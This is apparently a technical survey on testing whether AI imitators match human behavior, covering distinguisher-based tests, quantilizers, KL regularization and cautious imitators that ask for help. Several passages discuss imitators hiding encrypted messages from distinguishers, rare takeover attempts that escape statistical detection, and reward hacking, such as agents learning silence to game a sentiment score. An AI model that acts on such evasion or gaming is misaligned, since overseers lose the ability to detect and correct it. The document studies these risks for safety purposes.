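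The accuracy measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen batch written mostly by the suspect scores higher than one written mostly by another model. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 2,000 samples, Anubis achieved an AUROC above 0.9 at telling batches that were at least 90% the suspect's work from batches that were at most 30%. In every comparison, it did better than DetectGPT, an earlier detector designed for single texts. Canonne and colleagues report a reliability of at least 80% with 1,000 samples.

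This is far fewer samples than the worst-case bounds require for such a large domain. One likely reason is that short solutions to simple problems often repeat. The other source was also a different model, which nobody had trained to imitate the suspect. Repeating the experiment with people would take 328,000 human solutions, 2,000 for each problem.

Anubis also had to detect only large differences. It was supposed to accept a batch in which 10% of the samples came from another model, but an imitator that does something inhuman 10% of the time would be useless as the base for a quantilizer.

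How well the buckets would reveal a smaller error depends on how the error is spread across replies. Suppose the imitator gives 1% of its probability to one catastrophic reply. If no other reply is about as likely, that reply has its own bucket, and about 500 human samples would show that people's replies don't fall in it. If the same 1% is spread over thousands of catastrophic replies, each about as likely as an ordinary one, the proportion of replies in each bucket hardly changes. The tester then has to compare replies within a bucket, which again takes enough human samples for replies to repeat.

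## Testing against a limited set of distinguishers

The tests so far have to detect any mismatch of size ε, however obscure. Testing would take much less human data if M only had to closely match H on a chosen set of distinguishers (yes-or-no functions of an action). The number of samples would then depend on how large or varied that set is and need not grow with the number of possible actions.

### One recognizable event

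The simplest set has one distinguisher, which flags catastrophic actions. Suppose testers can recognize a catastrophe. If the imitator causes one with probability η or more per action, the probability of seeing none in m sampled actions is at most (1 − η)^m, or about e^(−ηm). This bound falls to 5% at m = ln(20)/η, or about 3/η. Testers who see no catastrophe in 3/η samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of a catastrophe per action is below η.

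For η = 10^-6, the test takes 3 million imitator samples and no human data, for both the menu and the 20-word replies. A pass limits the risk of catastrophe to 10^-4 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A total variation test needed 10^15 human samples to give the same limit for the menu.

The number of samples the test needs grows in proportion to T, the number of actions the imitator will take. Holding the total risk to 1% requires η = 0.01/T, and so 300T samples without a catastrophe. Checking each action before the imitator carries it out would take only T checks. Testing in advance therefore makes sense mainly when testers can recognize a catastrophe only by its consequences, which they can let happen in a simulation.

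The test depends on the testers recognizing catastrophes. If they miss half of all catastrophes at random, they need twice as many samples, but if they always miss one kind, they won't detect it however many samples they take.

### Many distinguishers at once

A larger set of distinguishers can detect more kinds of mismatch. Bun and colleagues define the fooling distance between H and M as the largest advantage of any distinguisher in the set. If the set contains every possible distinguisher, this is the total variation distance. If the only distinguisher for the refund clerks checks whether the clerk refused, the fooling distance is 0.05, half the total variation distance.

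Suppose the set has N distinguishers, and the tester knows how often each one says yes to the imitator's actions. The tester measures the same rates on m human samples and rejects M if any of them differs from the imitator's by more than ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, any one measured rate is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The chance that at least one of the N rates is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting 2N·e^(−mε²/2) equal to the error probability δ gives

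m = 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε²

If every measured rate is within ε/2 of its true value, the tester accepts a perfect imitator and rejects any imitator whose fooling distance is more than ε.

Because N appears only inside the logarithm, each doubling of N adds just 1.4/ε² samples, so the set can be enormous. It could include every program of up to a million bits, of which there are about 2^1,000,001. The table uses δ = 1/3. Its second row is for a hypothetical fixed AI judge that answers any yes-or-no question of up to 100 characters about a reply. The last two rows repeat the sample counts for an ordinary test of a known M, with constants set to one.

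| Distinguishers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 360 | 3.6 × 10^4 | 3.6 × 10^12 |
| Questions of up to 100 characters | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Programs of up to a million bits | 1.4 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| All, for the menu | 10^5 | 10^7 | 10^15 |
| All, for the replies | 10^42 | 10^44 | 10^52 |

Restricting the distinguishers to million-bit programs reduces the requirement for the replies at ε = 0.01 from 10^44 samples to about 10^10. It doesn't help for the menu, because a million bits can list any set of the million actions. These programs therefore include nearly every distinguisher, and measuring all their rates amounts to learning H.

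To make the test tolerant, so that it accepts any M whose fooling distance is at most τ, the tester moves the threshold to halfway between τ and ε, and the ε² in the formula becomes (ε − τ)². With τ = ε/2, the test takes four times as many samples. The same tolerance in total variation distance raised the requirement for the replies from 10^42 to 5 × 10^79.

The last column is so large because a shift of one in a million is hard to see when a distinguisher says yes about half the time. A quantilizer mostly needs protection from actions that people never take, and a different test can provide that with fewer samples. For each program that says yes to at least a fraction η of the imitator's actions, the tester checks that it says yes to at least one human sample. A program that flags only things people never do always fails this check. If M is perfect, a given program fails by bad luck with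 probability at most e^(−ηm), so the chance of any false alarm is at most N·e^(−ηm). The test therefore needs

m = ln(N/δ)/η

human samples. For million-bit programs and η = 10^-6, that is 7 × 10^11 instead of 1.4 × 10^18. For the 100-character questions it is 5.6 × 10^8. With K times as many samples, the test also accepts any M that meets the ratio bound K.

### Classes with infinitely many distinguishers

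Counting distinguishers doesn't work for an infinite class. Suppose the actions are prices, and each distinguisher checks whether the price lies between two limits. There are infinitely many pairs of limits, but the class is still very simple.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures this simplicity. It is the largest number of outcomes that the class can split in every possible way, so that for each subset of them, some distinguisher accepts the outcomes in the subset and rejects the others. For price ranges, d is 2, because no range can include the lowest and highest of three prices and leave out the middle one. Bun and colleagues give a test that compares the human and imitator rates for every distinguisher, as before, but needs only on the order of d/ε² samples, whatever M is.

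They also show that a tester that must work for every M needs at least on the order of √d samples. The birthday argument applies again, because people might use all d of these outcomes or only a random half of them. Some classes come close to this minimum. For example, if each distinguisher accepts a union of k price ranges, d is 2k and a test needs only √k/ε² samples. Other classes require nearly d samples.

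A second measure, Rademacher complexity, takes M into account. To compute it, we draw m actions from M, flip a coin for each, and find the distinguisher whose answers best match the flips, counting yes as heads and no as tails. Its score is the fraction of matches minus the fraction of mismatches, and the complexity is the average best score over many repetitions. A single distinguisher's score differs from zero by about 0.8/√m on average, by chance. If the class contains every distinguisher, the complexity is close to 1 until actions start to repeat, because some distinguisher matches any pattern of flips on distinct actions.

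Bun and colleagues prove that if the complexity at m samples is at most ε/16, a test needs no more than m human samples plus a number on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε². The tester first estimates the complexity from the human samples. If it is too high, H can't equal M, and the tester rejects. If it is low, no distinguisher in the class can fit noise well, so the measured rates are reliable and the tester can compare them with M's. The same approach works when M is a closed system.

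In the other direction, if the complexity at m samples is still above 4ε, every test needs at least on the order of √m samples. Suppose we draw m actions from M and split them at random into two halves. High complexity means that some distinguisher usually accepts noticeably more of one half than the other, so people who chose only from one half would differ from M in a way the class can detect. But by the birthday argument, far fewer than √m samples of their choices would look just like draws from M.

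The two bounds can be far apart. For a uniform M over the menu with every distinguisher allowed, the Rademacher complexity at m samples is about √(n/m) once m exceeds n. With n = 10^6, ε = 0.1 and constants set to one, the upper bound is n/ε², or 10^8 samples, and the lower bound is √n/ε, or 10^4. The true requirement is 10^5. Bun and colleagues note that each bound is nearly exact for some classes, so Rademacher complexity alone can't determine how many samples are needed.

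### Searching for a distinguisher

These tests need few samples, but they check every distinguisher in the class, and nobody can run 2^1,000,001 programs. In practice, developers would train a classifier to tell human actions from the imitator's. On an equal mixture of the two, the best classifier in a class has an error rate of

½ · (1 − fooling distance)

For the refund clerks, with every distinguisher allowed, this is 45%.

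A classifier that beats chance on fresh samples proves a mismatch, but one that doesn't may mean either that the imitator is good or that the training failed. Bun and colleagues show that failed training can be ruled out if the learning method always either finds a nearly optimal rule or reports that the data don't have the expected distribution. Such methods exist for small decision trees when the expected distribution is uniform over bit strings, but the distribution of human replies is far from uniform.

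In 2015, Christiano suggested limiting the adversary, in response to Taylor's cost constraint for quantilizers. No practical algorithm seemed able to satisfy the constraint for every cost function, so Christiano proposed protecting only against cost functions that a program can learn, and training the cost function and the agent together. Taylor replied that a second system could instead bet, at fixed odds, that an action came from the AI and not from the base distribution. Christiano pointed out that this version also covers only learnable costs.

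The odds determine which ratio the bets enforce. Suppose the action is equally likely to come from the imitator or from a person, and the bettor wins 1 in the first case and loses K in the second. Betting whenever an event E occurs earns, on average,

½ · (M(E) − K·H(E))

If no learnable strategy makes a profit, M meets the ratio bound K for every event that such a strategy can pick out. But rare events earn the bettor very little. Suppose the imitator does something one time in a million that people never do. A bettor who recognizes it wins once in 2 million rounds, and a bettor who doesn't recognize it would need millions of rounds to see an example.

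Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers training an imitator directly to fool a distinguisher, as in a generative adversarial network. If people always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the distinguisher can detect the imitator by checking the solutions. But if people send photos of cat drawings, and the imitator sends similar photos that contain hidden messages, the distinguisher may never detect them.

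The hidden messages show how much the limit on computing matters. Suppose the imitator encrypts its messages with a 256-bit key and puts them in at least 1% of its replies. A program much shorter than a million bits could find them if it contained the key. About 10^10 human replies are therefore enough, in principle, to expose the imitator. But a distinguisher that had to guess the key would have about 10^77 to try.

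Arbital describes the alternative of scoring the imitator by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This removes the incentive to hide messages, because any probability it puts on them lowers the score. But developers can't easily tell from the score how bad an imitator is. If it fails at Sudoku, its score is lower than it could be, but nobody knows the best possible score.

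Even so, training by prediction removes distinguishers. If a distinguisher flags the imitator's actions more often than people's, with an advantage of α, then multiplying the imitator's probability for every flagged action by e^(−α) and rescaling raises the average log-probability of human actions by at least α²/2. So if an imitator's average can't be raised by that much, no such distinguisher exists, provided the training could have produced the adjusted imitator.

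*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of this for recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time. The distinguishers see a human-written beginning and the next k tokens. If one of them has advantage α, a somewhat larger network can include it and reduce the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So, without knowing what the distinguishers are, developers can train one network and then a somewhat larger one. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), they can keep the first network, because no such distinguisher has an advantage of ε or more against it. With a randomly chosen starting size, two networks are enough at least 90% of the time.

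The theorem explains why prediction can produce coherent text, but its guarantee is impractical. For k = 20 and ε = 0.01, developers would have to detect a change in loss of about 10^-6 nats per token. With constants set to one, protection against distinguishers of 1,000 nodes requires a network of about 4 × 10^13 nodes, and the theorem's limit on its running time has more than a million digits. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

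### Would a dangerous imitator stand out?

Taylor has suggested basing a safety argument for imitation on distinguishers. Suppose the people being imitated are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and don't try to seize control. If the imitator were not corrigible, its actions would differ from theirs, and a distinguisher could detect the difference. Even a simple distinguisher could recognize taking over an AI lab by force as something a particular person wouldn't do. For subtler schemes, Taylor wanted to give the distinguisher access to the imitator's internal computations, and argued that noticing a malign plan should be no harder than inventing it.

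Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a similar argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation and, in their words, "easily distinguishable" from a person. They expect an advanced imitator to avoid such a basic mistake.

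The AI researcher David Krueger is less confident. In his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he argued that a good imitator of human decisions will probably learn to plan, because people plan, but may learn to do so slightly wrong. For example, people might plan only a limited distance ahead, and the imitator might learn the same process without the limit. It could then seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger acknowledged that such mistakes might be harmless and was very unsure how much the problem mattered. In reply to Taylor's argument, he doubted that developers would achieve indistinguishable imitation in time for it to help.

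Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to explain all of its training data. A model that acts like a person in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. The data also wouldn't suggest dangerous optimal planning, since no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, doesn't resemble that kind of planning.

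The argument is weaker for rare events. Suppose an imitator attempts a takeover one time in a billion and otherwise behaves exactly like a person. Even a distinguisher that recognizes every attempt has an advantage of only 10^-9, and the attempts raise the imitator's loss by only about 10^-9 nats. Although each attempt would be obvious, the imitator as a whole would be almost impossible to distinguish from people, so the pressure towards indistinguishability that Cohen and Hutter rely on would barely affect it.

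Their best defense is that rare errors are unlikely to amount to a takeover. If a takeover requires 100 coordinated actions, and each action has an independent 1% chance of being the wrong kind of error, the probability that all 100 are is 10^-200. Rare errors are dangerous only if they have a common cause, such as a planning process that takes control in certain situations. Krueger thinks imitation might produce such a process, but Cohen and Hutter think it very probably won't. Samples of ordinary behavior can't settle this, because the process might almost never be active in them.

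Testers can look for takeover attempts directly because they are recognizable. Ruling out a rate of 10^-9 takes about 3 billion imitator samples and no human samples, provided the test situations are like those the imitator will meet in use. Adding a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that rate to 10^-7.

### Surveys and other coarse comparisons

Many comparisons between models and people first reduce each action to something simpler, such as an answer on a survey. This can't increase the total variation distance, so if the simplified distributions are 0.2 apart, the full ones are at least 0.2 apart. A coarse comparison can therefore show that a model doesn't match people, but not that it does, because two distributions with no outcomes in common can become identical once simplified.

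In *PQMass*, Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2025) compare generated data with real data by dividing the space of outcomes into regions. They pick some of the samples as reference points, assign each remaining sample to the nearest one, and compare the counts with a chi-squared test. With 100 regions, n is effectively 100, and if M's probability for each region is known, a test at ε = 0.1 needs about 1,000 human samples. They recommend repeating the test with different regions, because an unlucky choice can hide a difference.

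Grouping replies into regions also makes rare errors harder to detect. Suppose an imitator gives catastrophic replies with probability 10^-4, and they fall in a region that contains 1% of human replies. The region's share rises from 1% to 1.01%, which takes on the order of a million samples to notice. A tester who could recognize catastrophic replies would need about 30,000 samples.

Comparing only averages can miss even more. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) placed the answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey on a scale from −1 to 1 and compared the average human answer with the average from each of four language models. All four models did better than random answers on over 80% of the questions. But if half of the people answer −1 and half answer 1, a model that always answers 0 matches their average exactly, even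 though the total variation distance between its answers and theirs is 1.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared whole distributions of answers. They combined 20 datasets of human responses, from more than 130 countries, into multiple-choice questions about moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinions and personality. One question asks whether to divert a train that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill two. They asked 45 language models to predict how a described group of people had answered. A model's score is

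100 · (1 − TV(people, model)/TV(people, uniform))

with the denominator averaged over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every answer the same probability scores about 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its predictions were roughly 59% as far from people's answers as a uniform guess was. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people disagree.

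These scores clearly rule out a match for the models tested, but for most of them the scores measure knowledge of people's answers more than behavior. Hu and colleagues asked the instruction-trained models to state percentages for each answer, because this gave better results than the models' own probabilities. An imitator, however, acts according to its own probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured the difference in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. GPT-4's stated percentages were on average 0.229 away from people's answers in total variation distance. Its own probabilities were 0.550 away, further than a uniform guess at 0.363. Even when the prompt gave the exact bias of a coin, models' probabilities for heads and tails were often badly wrong.

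A future model could score 100 on such a benchmark and still be a dangerous imitator. Surveys make imitation easy to test because each question has few possible answers, at most 26 in SimBench and usually fewer than 10. With 10 answers, about 1,000 respondents are enough to learn the human distribution to within 0.1. But a survey only covers the answers its writers included. In the train question, respondents can only flip the switch or do nothing, so the results can't show whether a model would do something else.

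## Imitators that bound their own probabilities by asking for help

No number of samples can certify a ratio bound for every imitator, but developers might be able to build an imitator that meets the bound by design. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this. It usually minimizes a predictive model's cross-entropy on human actions. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) explains that this cross-entropy equals the entropy of human behavior plus KL(H‖M), the KL divergence from people (H) to the model (M). Training can't change the entropy, so it lowers KL(H‖M), which hardly rises when the model gives a little probability to actions that people never take.

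### Penalties for straying from an imitator

Many language model developers already rely on an imitator in much the same way as a quantilizer does. They train a model M to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn a high reward, such as a score from another model that predicts people's ratings. The reward is an imperfect measure of what they want, so they subtract a penalty of β·KL(P‖M), where P is the distribution of the trained agent's actions. This is called KL regularization. If r(a) is the reward for action a, the best P under this penalty is

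P(a) = M(a)·e^(r(a)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so P(a) is at most e^(1/β)·M(a). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives this limit for image generators. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times M(a). The factor e^(1/β) does the same job as a quantilizer's 1/q, and it has the same weakness, because it limits P relative to M and not relative to H.

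In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell study a fixed budget for KL(P‖M) over the agent's whole lifetime. If M were exactly H, the agent could never do anything that people never do, because that would make the divergence infinite. The budget would protect less against things people do rarely. If people cause a disaster with probability 10^-9, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent cause it about half the time. A limit on total variation distance would be worse still, because even if M is perfect, the only actions the best agent takes more often than M are the ones its utility function ranks highest.

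The agent's divergence from H can be large even when its divergence from M is small, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, M takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies M exactly. Then KL(P‖M) is zero and KL(H‖M) is 0.005, but KL(P‖H) is infinite.

### Simple behavior in new situations

The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that even an ideal learner makes such mistakes in situations its data doesn't cover. That learner is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that considers every program that could be producing the data. It gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), so it favors simple explanations, and it predicts by averaging over them all.

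Suppose an event E has never happened in the training data. For every program that might describe people, there is a longer program that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward. The addition has to describe E, the reward, how much reward to aim for, and a search procedure. Say this takes Δ bits. The longer program then starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one. Both make the same predictions until E, so no earlier data can change that ratio. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of M's weight is on programs that pursue the reward. If P is the policy these programs follow, then for any sequence of actions

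M(sequence) ≥ 2^(−Δ)·P(sequence)

so KL(P‖M) is at most Δ·ln 2 nats. With Δ = 100, that is 69 nats for the whole of the agent's life after E. The agent can also wait for E, because copying M in the meantime uses none of its budget.

More training data barely helps, since it only rules out some of the simple events that could serve as E. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a clock always has some round number of seconds still to reach, such as 10^100, that takes few symbols to write.

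The theorem matters only if a near-maximal reward is dangerous. The concern in the paper is that a very capable agent could secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of how people reward it. An agent that only sampled from M might pursue the reward with a probability of just 2^(−100) or so, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation by itself is probably safe. The danger arises when an optimizer searches M's rare behavior for whatever earns the most reward. A tight limit on optimization would still help. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply a probability by at most 100, far too little to make an event of probability 2^(−100) likely.

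### The Mixtral experiment and later tests

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the paper tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a 256-token chat, while Mixtral played the student and also served as M. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were, and the limit on KL(P‖M) was 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat.

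With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5), and the short turns fitted more rewards into a chat. The agents used most of their nats in the first few empty turns, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agents couldn't make silence certain, but they used nearly all 10 to make it more likely. In automated comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated plain Mixtral a better teacher than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

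Doubling the chat length without raising the budget halved the divergence per token but did not make the agents more like Mixtral. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

An agent within 10 nats of real teachers could always behave in a way that occurs in only one in e^10, or about 22,000, of their conversations. The paper considers it implausible that teachers keep saying nothing even that often. If that is right, the agents strayed further from people than from Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't measure how often real teachers fall silent. The theorem's reward-seeking policies are simple because they are optimal, whereas silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, so that step of the argument remains untested.

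No one seems to have directly replicated the result on a newer model, but related experiments also suggest that the penalty is a weak safeguard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to please a judge model, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing the task well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training alone reduced reward hacking. A stronger penalty cancelled the improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of good and bad answers.

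According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a well-tuned penalty reliably keeps a model close to its starting point. This does not show how closely the starting point matches human behavior.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described all leading language models as KL-regularized in this way, but that is no longer a safe generalization. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, omits the KL penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that dropped the penalty, including one where it had kept the model so close to its original behavior that its math scores stopped improving.

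### Using the lowest plausible probability

The remedy that the paper proposes is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed earlier. It starts with a list of hypotheses about H, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees a person act. The list may be infinite, as long as one could number its members. For each decision, the imitator does the following:

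- It ranks the hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it.
- It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
- These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks a person to choose the action.

If one of the kept hypotheses equals H, the lowest probability that any of them gives action a is at most H(a). So M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action the imitator chooses without asking for help, which is a ratio bound with K = 1.

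The bound can fail only if the imitator ever drops the true hypothesis. Let w be that hypothesis's prior weight and v its current weight. When a person takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/v by B(a)/H(a), where H(a) is the probability of a under the true hypothesis and B(a) is the average probability of a under all the hypotheses, weighted by their current weights. The person's action is drawn from H, so the average of this factor is the sum of B(a) over the actions people might take. That sum is at most 1, so 1/v never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. The imitator can drop the true hypothesis only if v falls below α, which requires 1/v to grow by a factor of more than w/α. The probability that this ever happens is at most α/w. With α = w/100, the probability that the bound holds at every step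 is at least 99%.

An imitator that always asked would meet the bound too, so Cohen and colleagues also limit how often this one asks. If there are A possible actions, the sum of θ³ over all time has an expected value of at most

A·(24/w + 12)/α³

Since this is finite, θ has to shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose the imitator is learning from the shop clerks and considers three hypotheses. The accurate one equals H. The strict one has clerks grant fewer refunds than real clerks do. The dishonest one has them steal from the till 5% of the time, though real clerks never steal.

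| | Accurate | Strict | Dishonest | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Grant the refund | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.490 | 0.40 |
| Call the manager | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.20 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.205 | 0.15 |
| Steal | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so it steals from the till one time in a hundred. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then steal every time if it ranked stealing first. The cautious imitator never steals. It acts alone for 75% of customers and asks a clerk about the other 25%.

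With α = 0.005, the imitator keeps the accurate hypothesis forever with probability at least 99%. If the clerks it asks grant, call and refuse in exactly their usual proportions, about 50 of their decisions eliminate the dishonest hypothesis, and the imitator then asks for help with about 10% of customers. After about 230 decisions, when it has served about 2,000 customers, it also drops the strict hypothesis and stops asking. By then the cubes of θ add up to about 5, while the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^9, so the imitator may ask far less often than the theorem guarantees.

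Cohen and colleagues ran a larger simulation in which a travel agent picks restaurant types for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses. It asked the travel agent for help about 490 times in a run with roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

A quantilizer could use such an imitator as its base. If M's probabilities add up to at least q, the quantilizer can pick from the best actions in the usual way, and its expected cost is at most 1/q times the human's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is within the same KL divergence of H.

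The bound also holds over repeated choices. Suppose the imitator writes a 20-word reply one word at a time and hands the whole reply to a person as soon as it declines to choose a word. Then no reply it finishes is more likely than it would be under H, because a product of ratios that are each at most 1 is also at most 1. But if θ is 5% at each word, the imitator finishes only 36% of its replies.

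The guarantee is weaker for the imitator and its helpers taken together. In the refund example, the overall chance of a refund is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.525, slightly above the human 0.50, because the clerk may also choose a refund when asked for help. For each decision, the combined probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the human probability, but these factors multiply over a lifetime. An event that people would never cause stays impossible as long as the true hypothesis is kept. For rare events, the theorem is very weak. Over 2,000 customers, it limits the risk of a disaster to 1% only if clerks alone would cause one with probability below about 10^-400,000.

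### Why this does not contradict the lower bounds

A tester's verdict must be reliable for every possible H. The cautious imitator's guarantee holds only if H is on its list, and the imitator can decline to act when it has too little information.

In the earlier case, people either choose uniformly from the menu of a million actions or never take one unknown action. The list has a million and one hypotheses, and α has to be small enough to keep all of them at first. For every action, one hypothesis implies that people never take it, so all the lowest probabilities start at zero and the imitator always asks. Once a person takes an action, the hypothesis that excluded it is ruled out, and the imitator can take that action too. If people do choose uniformly, the imitator can act by itself 63% of the time after a million human choices. It needs about 1.4 × 10^7 choices to see nearly every action,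 about as many as a test of the ratio bound needs, but it can take the actions it has already seen while it learns and still stay within the bound.

With the same kind of list for the 10^80 replies, the imitator could only repeat replies that people had already given. To learn faster, it needs a list that leaves out most conceivable distributions or gives them very little weight. The guarantee then depends on the choice of list and weights. An infinite list always includes hypotheses with prior weights below α, and if one of those is true, the theorem gives no guarantee. Developers also generally can't check from a feasible number of samples that H is on the list, for the same reason that they couldn't confirm the structure of a Bayesian network.

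### Obstacles to building one

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for realistic behavior. Its most general list contains every program, which makes the calculation impossible. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the calculation possible in principle, but still far too slow to use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that can ask a mentor for help, and notes that an earlier Bayesian method of this kind is also intractable without strong assumptions. The paper's own guarantee gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions grows.

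Developers would also have to set α below the prior weight of a hypothesis they can't identify. If they choose a very small α to be safe, the limit on asking becomes enormous. For example, if the true hypothesis is a 100-bit program, α is a hundredth of its weight and the imitator chooses among 10,000 words, the limit on the sum of θ³ is 6 × 10^131. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which people make every decision, since this would usually raise the true hypothesis's weight before the imitator began to act.

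A few trained networks could replace the list. In one setting, Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling makes a single draw and outputs each response with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, or else declines. None of the networks has to equal H. For a ratio bound K, it is enough that, for each action, at least one network gives it at most K times the probability that H does.

But networks that learned from similar data in similar ways may share their errors. If they all give stealing a probability of at least 1%, so does the ensemble. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* therefore does not endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that they cover all the relevant hypotheses.

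Ensembles may also decline too often. In a small demonstration by Kalai and colleagues, one of three image sources hid a card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures in 30 attempts, and it always gave an answer if allowed four draws. But it needed only two sources to agree, and one of the two honest sources was a copy of the other. Separately trained language models may agree much less, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of a reply. If the lowest probabilities the models give each possible next word add up to 0.9 at every step, an imitator finishes 12% of 20-word replies but fewer than one in 10^45 replies of 1,000 words.

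The design also needs people who can answer promptly for as long as the imitator runs, and who choose as they would have without the imitator. They should take over whole replies, since someone else may not finish a reply the way its writer would have. The theorem about rare events also assumes that the rest of the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or a person chose it.

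Even a perfect version would limit what an AI system could do. One commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. The paper predicts that such an agent would be safe and somewhat better than people, but not the best possible. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could consistently match the best of 22,000 human attempts. This would be a large improvement on tasks that people sometimes do very well, but it would not help with tasks at which every human attempt fails.
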